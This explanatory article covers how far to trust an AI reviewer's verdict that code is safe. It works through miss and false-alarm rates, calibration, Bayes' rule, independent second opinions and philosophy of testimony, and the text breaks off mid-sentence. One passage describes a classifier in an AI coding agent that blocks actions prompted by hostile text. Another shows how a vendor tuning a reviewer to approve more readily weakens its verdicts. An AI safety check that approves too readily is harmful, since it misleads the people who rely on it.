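# How much weight to give an AI's judgement that something is safe

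## What an AI safety verdict is and how its reliability is measured

An AI safety verdict is an AI system's statement that an artifact is safe or unsafe to use. The artifact may be a code change, a software package, a configuration file, a smart contract or a command that a program is about to run. Most such verdicts concern computer security, and AI systems now issue them routinely during software development.

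Suppose a developer at an online shop writes a page where customers can look up an order by its number, and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add new code to a shared codebase. An AI reviewer reads the change and reports "no security issues found". A colleague who has not read every line must now decide whether to merge the change into the shop's software.

If the page shows order 123 to any logged-in customer who types that number, and not only to the customer who placed the order, it has a vulnerability. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger. An exploit is a working way to do that, such as a script that tries one order number after another and saves the addresses it gets back. A patch is a code change that removes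 the weakness, such as a check that the order belongs to the person asking, and somebody has to judge whether the patch itself is safe.

A public vulnerability may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines this as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so that different people can be sure they mean the same one. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that the catalogue covers publicly disclosed flaws. The shop's order page would have no entry because nobody outside the company has seen the code, so "no known CVEs" is a much weaker statement than "no vulnerabilities".

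### Who gives the verdict, and in what form

Sometimes an AI judges the safety of an artifact it made itself. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had a model write code and then asked it, in a separate request, for the probability that the code was secure.

A separate model can do the reviewing instead. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several AI agents read a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step then checks the possible faults they find against what the code actually does. The reviewer may be less separate than it seems, though. If the shop's developer wrote the order page with Claude, Anthropic's model, and then ran this service, Claude would be reviewing code it had helped write.

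A classifier gives its verdict to a program, and usually no person sees it. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model checks actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic warns that this mode "does not guarantee safety". If the classifier's server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses to run the action. When a run of Anthropic's Code Review times out, however, the service posts no findings and does not block the merge, and only the check's title shows that the review never finished.

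The simplest verdict is a yes or no. On the code-hosting site GitHub, every review by the AI assistant Copilot now states whether the change is ready to approve (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). By default this does not affect merging, but administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a codebase requires. A probability carries more information, since a 0.97 and a 0.55 chance of being safe may both become "safe" in a yes-or-no verdict.

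The third form is an empty list of findings, which is easy to read too much into. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, has its product post the sentence "No actionable comments were generated in the recent review", and tells customers that this means they do not need to do anything else before merging. The UK Ministry of Justice is more cautious about a rival product, Copilot, and says in its guidance that Copilot reviews do not replace human review, security review or testing.

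An empty list of findings means that no suspicion met the reviewer's threshold for reporting, which can be high. Anthropic's prompt for security reviews, *security-review.md*, instructs the model to flag only issues that it is more than 80 percent confident an attacker could exploit. The stated reason is: "Better to miss some theoretical issues than flood the report with false positives." If a reviewer has three independent suspicions about a change, each with a 60 percent chance of being real, this rule keeps all three out of the report. A colleague would then see a clean result even though the chance that at least one suspicion is real is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent.

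### What "safe" covers

Whether the order page is safe depends on where it runs. It leaks customers' addresses on a public website, but the same code does no harm on an internal network where only warehouse staff can open it and all of them are allowed to see every order. Deciding such cases requires a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about who might attack, what they can reach, and which harms count.

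Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the manual for a product that scans whole codebases, shows how much a verdict depends on these assumptions. The product keeps a threat model for each project, recording how the code runs in practice, who has access to it and which risks the owner has accepted. It uses this threat model to decide what to flag and how severe to rate it. One of the manual's examples is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input field. The product rates such a flaw behind a login "high" if it lets the attacker read and change data, and "medium" if it exposes only a few harmless fields. Anthropic concedes that the threat model can miss facts about deployment because Claude writes it from the code.

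The reviewer's instructions contain other assumptions, which the person reading the verdict may never see. *security-review.md* tells the model to assume that an attacker can't control environment variables (settings that a program reads from the machine it runs on). It also excludes whole classes of problem, including denial of service (knocking a system offline) and outdated third-party libraries. Anthropic says it leaves out the libraries because other processes handle them. That may be true in a large company, but if a company has no such process, an empty list of findings is no evidence that its libraries are free of published vulnerabilities.

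A verdict also covers only what the reviewer read. The same prompt restricts the review to problems that the change introduces, so existing vulnerabilities go unreported. GitHub notes that Copilot does not review files that an organisation has hidden from it. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* states that its reviewer flags only issues in the two most urgent priority classes. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that many security failures come from system configuration, authentication processes, infrastructure and user behaviour, none of which a tool that reads source code can observe.

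Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings because the agents take a new path through the code each time, so a second scan might find problems that a clean first scan missed. The tool records what it examined, which version of the code it read and the level of effort it used. Someone deciding how much weight to give a clean result would want these details, which a bare "no issues found" omits.

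### Counting the errors

Measuring a reviewer's reliability starts with a set of artifacts already known to be safe or unsafe. For example, the reviewer might label each of 100 code changes "safe" or "unsafe", when 20 of them are known to be unsafe.

| | Reviewer says "unsafe" | Reviewer says "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really unsafe | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Really safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

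The miss rate is the share of unsafe artifacts that the reviewer calls safe: 6 of 20, or 30 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe artifacts that it calls unsafe, 8 of 80, or 10 percent. Precision looks at the warnings only and asks how many were right. Here that is 14 of 22, about 64 percent. (Where a reviewer lists several flaws per artifact, precision counts flaws.)

Developers notice low precision because false warnings waste their time, but precision doesn't count the 6 unsafe changes that the reviewer missed. A reviewer that raised only one warning in the whole set, and was right, would have a precision of 100 percent and a miss rate of 95 percent. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The reviewer in the table gets 86 of 100 changes right, but a program that printed "safe" every time would get 80 right without catching any unsafe changes.

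Precision also changes with the mix of safe and unsafe artifacts, even when the reviewer's error rates stay the same. If the same 20 unsafe changes were mixed with 980 safe ones, the reviewer would still catch 14 but would raise 98 false alarms, so precision would fall to 14 of 112, or 12.5 percent. A team can therefore learn little from precision measured on a test set that is half unsafe code about precision on its own pull requests, where flaws are presumably much rarer.

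A reviewer that warns more readily misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. The 80 percent rule in *security-review.md* is one choice of how to balance these two error rates. A miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer can reach zero misses by calling everything unsafe.

### Measuring stated probabilities

When the verdict is a probability, one measure of its reliability is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of cases that turn out to be safe. If a reviewer gives each of ten changes a 0.9 probability of being safe, it is calibrated at that level if nine are safe and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only six are.

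Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils this down to one figure. The method sorts the artifacts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that really were safe, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of artifacts in bin $i$, $N$ is the total number of artifacts, acc is the share of a bin's artifacts that were safe, and conf is their average stated probability of being safe. Suppose a reviewer assigns a probability of 0.9 to 50 changes, of which 35 are safe, and 0.6 to another 50, of which 30 are safe. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. Siddiq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model always states 100 percent confidence but is right 20 percent of the time, which gives an ECE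 of 0.8.

The Brier score measures the error on each artifact separately, then averages the errors. Each error is the squared difference between the stated probability of safety and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the artifact is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so lower is better. A stated probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 on a safe artifact and 0.81 on an unsafe one, for an average of 0.41. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

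Siddiq and colleagues add a measure of the most dangerous error, called the false trust rate. It is the share of all outputs that are insecure even though the model put their probability of being secure at 0.8 or higher. Because the denominator is all outputs, a model that seldom writes insecure code will have a low rate no matter how badly it judges the few insecure outputs.

Safety scores can also be judged on discrimination, which is how well they separate safe artifacts from unsafe ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen safe artifact gets a higher safety score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting half. Suppose two safe changes score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsafe ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The safe change scores higher in three of the four safe–unsafe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.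 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

A reviewer can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help. If a reviewer rated each of the 100 changes in the earlier example at 0.8 without reading any of them, its ECE would be zero, because exactly 80 are safe, but its AUROC would be 0.5. The reviewer in the table would also have an ECE of zero if it rated changes by the fraction that are actually safe, giving 72/78, or about 0.92, to each change it calls safe and 8/22, or about 0.36, to each change it flags. Its AUROC, however, would be 0.80. The Brier score partly reflects this difference, at 0.16 for the constant answer and about 0.11 for the reviewer that reads the code.

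This can happen in real measurements. In one method, Siddiq and colleagues have a model write 20 solutions to the same task and assign each solution the share of the 20 that pass the security check. That estimate is perfectly calibrated for the task, but it can't be used to choose which solutions to throw away because it is the same for all 20.

Poor calibration is less serious when the scores still separate safe changes from unsafe ones. A reviewer that gave 0.99 to every safe change and 0.97 to every unsafe one would be far too confident about the unsafe ones, but a team that had noticed the pattern could separate the two groups perfectly with a threshold of 0.98. Rescaling the scores can correct bad calibration, given enough cases with known answers, but it can't distinguish between safe and unsafe changes that received the same score.

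### Why "unsafe" is easier to confirm than "safe"

The table assumed that someone knew which 80 changes were safe, but no observation can prove that a change is safe. Proof is available only for unsafe changes. For example, a script that returns strangers' addresses proves that the order page is unsafe, provided the threat model includes an attacker who can run it, and anyone who doubts the result can run the script again.

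Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why a period without incidents does not show that a system is secure. Calling a system secure means claiming that certain bad things will never happen. A period without incidents is consistent with that claim, but also with an attack that has not come yet. For example, Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not show that the password was secure.

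One way round the difficulty is to define security as meeting a list of goals, which a reviewer can check. Herley replies that an attacker may do something the list doesn't cover, so a system can meet every goal and harm can still occur. Proofs go further than tests, but they too depend on assumptions about what an attacker can do. The survey *SoK* (2024) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core. Researchers had formally proved that information in seL4 flows only where the security policy permits, but five years later Spectre, a processor flaw, broke that property.

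Testing has the same limit. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that it can reveal bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this is an overstatement, because if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, someone can test them all. Even when the inputs are infinite, tests show that the function works on the ones they covered, but attackers can choose inputs that nobody tested.

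When a study labels an artifact "safe", it means that nobody has found a flaw in it so far. Siddiq and colleagues count code as secure if it passes its functional tests and the exploit tests written for that task fail against it. That rule is sensible, but a different kind of attack could still succeed. Errors in such labels can make the measured rates too high or too low. If two of the 72 changes counted as correctly called "safe" by the reviewer in the table hide an unnoticed flaw, the reviewer's real miss rate is 8 of 22, about 36 percent instead of 30. If two of its eight false alarms were real discoveries, the miss rate drops to 6 of 22, about 27 percent, and precision rises from 64 percent to 73.

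## How a "safe" verdict should change a reviewer's belief

No observation can prove a change safe, so a "safe" verdict can lower the probability of a flaw but not to zero. How much it lowers that probability depends on the prior, which is the probability of a flaw before the verdict, and on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the AI reviewer calls safe changes "safe" with how often it calls unsafe changes "safe".

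### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of changes like the shop's order page contain a serious flaw, and that the AI reviewer has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Out of 1,000 such changes, 100 have a flaw, and the reviewer calls 20 of those safe. It also calls 810 of the 900 sound changes safe. Of the 830 changes it calls safe, 20 have a flaw, so for a colleague who hears "safe", the chance of a flaw falls from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent.

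Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. With $S$ for "the change is safe", $U$ for "the change is unsafe" and $v$ for the verdict, it reads:

$$P(S\mid v)=\frac{P(v\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(v)},\qquad P(U\mid v)=\frac{P(v\mid U)\,P(U)}{P(v)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(v)$ and leaves the odds form:

$$\frac{P(S\mid v)}{P(U\mid v)}=\frac{P(v\mid S)}{P(v\mid U)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(U)}$$

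After the verdict, the odds that the change is safe equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For a "safe" verdict, the likelihood ratio is one minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the miss rate, which gives 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Prior odds of 9 to 1 therefore become 40.5 to 1, which means that one in every 41.5 changes judged safe is flawed.

The same "safe" verdict is less reassuring when the change was riskier to begin with. If half of all changes to a fragile part of the software have had serious flaws, the verdict raises the odds that a change is safe from 1 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which still leaves an 18 percent chance of a serious flaw. A weak reviewer's verdict barely changes the estimate. With a miss rate of 80 percent, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a 10 percent prior chance of a flaw falls only to about 9 percent. The table shows the chance of a flaw after a "safe"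 verdict, with the false-alarm rate kept at 10 percent.

| Prior | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 20% | Miss rate 50% | Miss rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 47% |

The false-alarm rate affects the weight of a "safe" verdict much less than the miss rate does. If the reviewer in the example never raised a false alarm, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 4.5 to 5, whereas halving its miss rate would double the ratio to 9. False alarms matter more for an "unsafe" verdict. From the same reviewer, that verdict multiplies the odds of safety by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, and raises the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 47 percent.

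### Second opinions

A team that wants more assurance might ask a second AI reviewer with the same error rates. If the two make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 20.25 (4.5 × 4.5). Two "safe" verdicts then raise the odds of safety to about 182 to 1 and lower the chance of a flaw to about 0.5 percent. Of the 1,000 changes, the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 flawed ones that the first passed, so both reviewers pass 4 flawed changes and 729 sound ones.

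Now suppose that the second reviewer repeats 90 percent of the first one's misses, letting through 18 of those 20 flawed changes. If it still clears 90 percent of the sound ones, 729 of them remain, and the chance of a flaw is 18/747, or 2.4 percent, the same as before the team asked the second reviewer. If the second reviewer instead cleared every sound change the first had cleared, the chance would be 18/828, or 2.2 percent, which is hardly better.

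What counts is the second verdict's likelihood ratio *given the first*:

$$\frac{P(\text{second "safe"}\mid S,\ \text{first "safe"})}{P(\text{second "safe"}\mid U,\ \text{first "safe"})}$$

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, a "safe" from the second multiplies the odds that a change is sound by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the second reviewer also passes 90 percent of the flawed changes that the first passed, the multiplier is 0.9/0.9, or 1, although the second reviewer may be just as accurate on its own as before. After a "safe" from the first reviewer, the chance of a flaw is 2.4 percent. An "unsafe" from an independent second reviewer would raise it to 16 percent. An "unsafe" from the overlapping reviewer leaves it at 2.4 percent, because that reviewer flags 10 percent of both the flawed changes (2 of 20) and the sound ones (81 of 810) that the first passed.

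A reviewer can easily collect several "safe" verdicts that share the same blind spot without meaning to. Anthropic's prompt for security reviews excludes outdated third-party libraries, so ten runs with that prompt should give ten clean results on a change whose only fault is an outdated library. Two different models may also share blind spots, and only measurement can show how much they overlap. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a method that fails in different ways, such as a test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's order.

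### When another review pays

A 2.4 percent chance of a flaw may be fine for one piece of software and reckless for another. Further review pays when

$$p \times d \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the change has a flaw, $d$ is the chance that the further review would catch it, $L$ is the loss that an uncaught flaw would cause on average, and $C$ is the cost of the review.

Suppose a leak of customers' addresses would cost the shop $500,000, and attackers find and use about one in ten such flaws, so $L$ is $50,000. A security engineer can examine the page for $400 and would catch 60 percent of the flaws that the AI reviewer missed. After one "safe" verdict, the engineer's review is worth 0.024 × 0.6 × $50,000, or about $720, so the shop should pay for it. After two independent "safe" verdicts, the review is worth only about $160, and the shop can merge without it. If the second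 reviewer mostly repeats the first one's misses, the review is still worth $720, and a team that treated the verdicts as independent would skip a review it needed.

The value of $d$ must apply to flaws the AI missed, since those are the only ones left. An engineer who finds 60 percent of all flaws but tends to overlook the same subtle ones as the AI might catch only 30 percent of those the AI missed. The review would then be worth about $360, less than it costs. The page would be no safer than before, so the shop should look for a different kind of check.

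*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, analyses the same kind of choice for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is between the two.

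The order page also has two such thresholds. Review is worth its cost once the probability of a flaw, $p$, exceeds $400/(0.6 × $50,000), or 1.3 percent. Suppose the shop could also replace the page with a well-tested component for $4,000. If repairs are free, reviewing and then merging the page costs $400 plus the 40 percent of expected losses that the engineer fails to prevent, or $400 + $20,000$p$. That exceeds the cost of replacement once $p$ passes 18 percent.

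A "safe" verdict affects the decision only if it moves the probability of a flaw across one of these thresholds. Starting from 10 percent, a single verdict from the better reviewer cuts the risk by three quarters, but the shop is still between the thresholds, so the engineer should look at the page anyway. On the internal warehouse network, where a flaw might cost $5,000, the engineer's review would not be worth its cost even without an AI verdict, because the expected saving is only 0.1 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $300.

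### Whether trust needs a track record

All these calculations start from given error rates for the AI reviewer. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs evidence of a speaker's reliability before believing what the speaker reports.

David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* that "a wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence." For testimony, that evidence is our experience that reports of a certain kind have usually matched the facts. Hume also thought that a report loses force as the reported fact becomes more unusual, an effect that the prior captures in Bayes' rule. His test for a miracle is to ask which would be stranger, the event or the falsehood of the report. For the order page, the reviewer wrongly clears a flawed change in 2 percent of all cases and rightly clears a sound one in 81 percent, so belief is reasonable. With a prior of 50 percent, those figures become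 10 percent and 45 percent, and belief is still reasonable but much weaker.

Hume's standard is hard to meet for "safe" verdicts, because a flaw in a change the AI reviewer called safe may go unnoticed for years. A team that wants the kind of record Hume had in mind has to create it, for example by planting flaws in test changes and counting how many the reviewer catches.

On the opposing view, listeners are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces this view to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid and names C. A. J. Coady among its modern defenders. Coady objects that nobody could gather the evidence Hume demands. To check Alice's reports I may need Bill's word, and to check Bill's I may need Carly's, so I either go in a circle or never finish. We also lack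 the time to verify more than a small part of what we have learned about history or medicine. Yet we seem entitled to believe a stranger in a foreign city who says our hotel is three blocks away.

On Coady's view, the colleague could believe the verdict "no security issues found" on the order page unless something counted against it, but anyone who knows that AI reviewers miss flaws already has a reason for doubt. The argument from circularity is also weaker here than in ordinary life. A team that checked one AI reviewer with a second and the second with a third would be reasoning in the circle Coady describes, but it can avoid this circularity by running an attack against the page and observing the result. Reid trusted testimony because people have a natural disposition to tell the truth, which doesn't directly support trusting software.

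Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the blanket right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She thinks the hearer must judge whether the speaker is sincere in this statement and competent on its subject, but need not survey all human testimony. On everyday matters, such as what someone had for breakfast, the hearer may presume competence unless something seems amiss. On subjects where people often go wrong, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities. The security of a web page is clearly such a subject. Fricker adds that a speaker's manner often reveals insincerity but not honest error, so the confident tone of a review comment is poor evidence that it is right.

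She also ranks a speaker's track record below an understanding of why the speaker made the claim, and the order page shows why that can matter. Suppose the AI reviewer's 20 percent miss rate holds only for flaws its instructions cover, and half of the flawed changes have faults that those instructions exclude. Of 1,000 changes, 50 then have a flaw the reviewer looks for, and it clears 10 of them. Another 50 have a flaw it ignores, and it clears 45 of them, the same 90 percent as for sound changes. It also clears 810 sound changes, so the chance of a flaw after "safe" is 55/865, or 6.4 percent instead of 2.4. Someone who has read the instructions could predict this without waiting for failures to accumulate.

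### Testifier or instrument

Hume, Coady and Fricker were writing about people. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions that lead most theories to deny that a machine can testify. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust rather than merely rely on, meaning that it can betray them. Freiman reports that Fricker has called recorded station announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger can reasonably believe them.

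Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved and that seem to the listener like a person's. A written review of the order page would qualify, but a classifier's signal to another program presumably would not, since there is no listener to find it humanlike. The two could still have identical error rates, in which case the odds form would give them the same weight.

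Other papers classify AI outputs differently. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, finds problems in grouping beliefs acquired from conversational AI with those acquired from instruments, and proposes a new taxonomy. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* recommends modelling an AI as a testifier without asserting that it is one. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people in many areas already treat AI outputs as testimony by challenging them, citing them and accepting corrections from them.

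In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that an AI's statement gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless one or more people accept responsibility for it. If they are right, this would undermine the calculation itself. They build on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks in and announces that the house is on fire, but does not understand the words well enough to grab a favourite toy and flee. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot bear responsibility for what they output and so cannot "stand behind their words".

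This seems too strong as a claim about evidence. If the AI reviewer clears 90 percent of sound changes and 20 percent of flawed ones, its "safe" verdict multiplies the odds that a change is sound by 4.5, whether or not anyone answers for it, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. But Sparrow and Flenady have a point that somebody has to vouch for those two percentages. Anthropic declines to vouch for any single verdict when it warns that Claude Code's auto mode does not guarantee safety. If the order page leaks addresses, the person who approved the merge will have to explain why they accepted a 2.4 percent risk and where that number came from.

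### Disagreeing with the verdict

The colleague may have read the code herself and reached the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call evidence about how well a person has judged her evidence *higher-order evidence*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists disagreement with an equally informed and thoughtful person as a source of it. Calibrationism, one family of views on how to respond to such evidence, holds that we should trust a judge as we would a measuring instrument, according to how reliable it is. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) discusses whether people should treat their own beliefs this way as well as other people's.

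Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, attribute a simple version to the philosopher White and call it Guess Calibration: my confidence in any conclusion I draw should equal my expected reliability on the matter. They explain that the relevant figure is reliability given the conclusion actually reached. In the running example, that is 810/830, or 97.6 percent, when the AI reviewer reports "safe", and 80/170, or 47 percent, when it reports "unsafe". With these figures, the rule agrees with Bayes. Using the reviewer's overall accuracy of about 89 percent instead would leave the colleague less confident after a "safe" than the 0.9 they started with.

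Sliwa and Horowitz object to Guess Calibration with the case of Anton, an anaesthetist who correctly works out that his patient needs dose B. The hospital's chef then tells him, mistakenly, that he has eaten mushrooms that leave doctors right only 60 percent of the time. In the next room, Anna studies the same data, wrongly settles on dose A and hears the same story. Under Guess Calibration, both are fully rational so long as each lowers their confidence in their own answer to 60 percent, even though Anna misread the evidence. Sliwa and Horowitz instead propose *Evidential Calibration*, on which confidence in the conclusion that the evidence actually favours should equal the expected reliability of one's educated guess, so Anton and Anna should both be 60 percent confident in dose B.

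Suppose two tired colleagues, each right 60 percent of the time in this state, read the order page. Ada notices that nothing checks whose order it is and concludes that the page is unsafe. Ben misses this and concludes that it is safe. Under Guess Calibration, each should be 60 percent confident in their own answer. Under Evidential Calibration, both should be 60 percent confident that the page is unsafe, because the code supports that answer. If the AI reviewer now reports "safe" and its errors are independent of theirs, Ada's odds of safety rise from 2:3 to 3:1. She would then give the the flaw she correctly identified only a 25 percent chance of being real.

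Evidential Calibration better explains what Ben got wrong, but it can't help him notice the mistake, because the code seems to him to support his answer. Ada could help by pointing to where the check should be, or by requesting somebody else's order and seeing whether it appears. The 60 percent figure describes tired reviewers in general. Reviewers who can name the missing check have a much better record, so they should be more confident than that figure suggests.

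Sliwa and Horowitz also argue against keeping full confidence in a conclusion while doubting that you judged the evidence well. If Anton did this for a long series of patients, he could count every confident answer as a success and conclude, without an independent check, that the mushrooms had not affected him. Sliwa and Horowitz call this *bootstrapping*. A software team can do the same with an AI reviewer. If it merges 200 changes that the reviewer called safe and then cites 200 correct verdicts as a reason to trust the reviewer, its only evidence that those verdicts were correct is the reviewer's own judgement.

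### When the source has an interest

Hume listed an interest in the matter among the reasons for suspecting a witness. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled how such an interest affects messages that cost nothing to send, which economists call cheap talk. In their model, a sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a signal, and the receiver then acts in a way that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the most informative equilibrium serves the receiver better as the two parties' preferences get closer.

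A simple case shows how the information drains away. Let the true risk of a change lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The receiver wants to act on the true risk, while the sender would like her to act as if the risk were lower by an amount $b$. Suppose there are two messages, "low risk" for anything below a cutoff $a$ and "high risk" for anything above it. A receiver who understands this takes "low" to mean $a/2$ on average and "high" to mean $(1+a)/2$. For the cutoff to hold, a sender who sees a risk of exactly $a$ must have no preference between the messages, so the sender's ideal, $a-b$, must lie halfway between those averages:

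$$a-b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1+a}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{1}{2}+2b$$

With no conflict of interest, the cutoff between the two messages is 0.5, the middle of the range. When the conflict of interest $b$ is 0.1, the cutoff moves to 0.7, so "low risk" covers everything from harmless changes to fairly dangerous ones, and the receiver should treat it as a risk of 0.35. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the cutoff is 1, so the sender would say "low risk" about everything and the receiver should ignore the message.

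Something similar can happen even if an AI reviewer has no preferences and doesn't plan its messages. The companies that train, instruct and sell it have interests, and customers may prefer a product that seldom delays their work. Suppose a vendor tunes the shop's reviewer to approve more readily, so that its false-alarm rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent and its miss rate rises from 20 percent to 60 percent. Developers would see fewer useless warnings, but the likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict would drop from 4.5 to 1.6, and the verdict would lower a 10 percent prior probability that a change is unsafe only to 6.4 percent. The author of the change also has an interest in getting it approved, which matters more if he can resubmit it until it passes.

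Sobel and Crawford's result applies to messages that the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with models in which information is verifiable, so a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A bare "no issues found" is cheap talk because the colleague has no way to check it. If she is given a script that fetches a stranger's order, she can verify it by running it, so she can rely on it even if she distrusts its source.

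### When the error rates are unknown

This arithmetic depends on the miss rate, which nobody knows for the order page. A vendor may publish a figure from a benchmark, but the benchmark's programs differ from the shop's in language, size and kind of flaw. In the earlier table of 100 changes, the reviewer missed 6 of the 20 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 30 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 52 percent, even if the shop's code perfectly resembles the test set.

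Part of the reply is to choose a better reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate the rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar point in the debate about testimony. Your friends are probably very reliable about their taste in music and less so about politics, so it makes little sense to ask how reliable testimony is in general. Likewise, the shop should prefer the reviewer's miss rate on missing ownership checks to its miss rate on all flaws. But a narrower class contains fewer cases, and if a team has only three that closely resemble the current one, the rate they give is nearly worthless.

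A reviewer should also work with a range of miss rates. If the miss rate is between 10 and 60 percent, a "safe" verdict lowers a 10 percent prior chance of a flaw to between 1.2 and 6.9 percent. A reviewer who needs one number can weight each possible miss rate by how likely she thinks it is, which is how Sliwa and Horowitz define expected reliability. If 10 and 60 percent are equally likely, the expected miss rate is 35 percent and the chance of a flaw is 4.1 percent. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 9 and 1.5, instead gives 5.25 and a chance of 2.1 percent, about half the correct figure. Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) extends an earlier rule for correcting one's confidence to cases where the evidence about one's reliability is itself uncertain.

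Uncertainty about the miss rate also weakens second opinions. Suppose two AI reviewers are equally likely to be both good at catching this kind of flaw, missing 10 percent, or both bad at it, missing 60 percent, and their errors are otherwise independent. The chance that both miss a flaw is the average of 1 percent and 36 percent, or 18.5 percent. Squaring their average miss rate of 35 percent would give only about 12 percent. After two "safe" verdicts, the chance of a flaw is 2.5 percent, but a calculation that ignored the shared uncertainty would give 1.7 percent.

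Often the decision doesn't require a precise miss rate. In the shop's case, the engineer's review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 1.3 percent. If that chance starts at 10 percent, a "safe" verdict lowers it below 1.3 percent only if the AI reviewer misses fewer than about 11 percent of flaws. So the colleague doesn't need to know whether the true miss rate is 20 percent or 50 percent. She should ask the engineer to look unless she has good evidence that the AI reviewer catches at least nine in ten flaws of this kind.

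## Benchmark tests of how often AI reviewers miss vulnerabilities

Detection benchmarks provide evidence of how many flaws an AI reviewer catches. Researchers show a model code samples that they already know to be safe or vulnerable, then count its misses and false alarms.

### How researchers build a benchmark

Most benchmarks start with security fixes in open-source software. When developers repair a vulnerability, they save the repair as a commit, a record of which lines changed. Researchers use public vulnerability databases to find these commits, then extract each function, or named block of code, that changed. They label the version before the fix "vulnerable" and the version after it "safe". After removing duplicates, they show each version to a model separately, ask for a verdict in a fixed format and compare it with the label.

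If the shop's order page went into a benchmark, the two versions would differ only by the line that checks whose order it is.

On vulnerable samples alone, a reviewer that flags everything gets a perfect score. Adding safe samples exposes it, but if they are unrelated code, a model can still do well by learning what risky code tends to look like, for example by flagging every function that copies memory. Pairing each vulnerable function with its own fix takes away this shortcut, because both versions contain the risky operation and only one handles it properly. A reviewer can respond to a pair in four ways:

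| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ($C$) | "unsafe" | "safe" |
| Both flagged ($F$) | "unsafe" | "unsafe" |
| Both cleared ($B$) | "safe" | "safe" |
| Reversed ($R$) | "safe" | "unsafe" |

If the letters stand for each outcome's share of all pairs, the miss rate is $B+R$ and the false-alarm rate is $F+R$. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict is therefore

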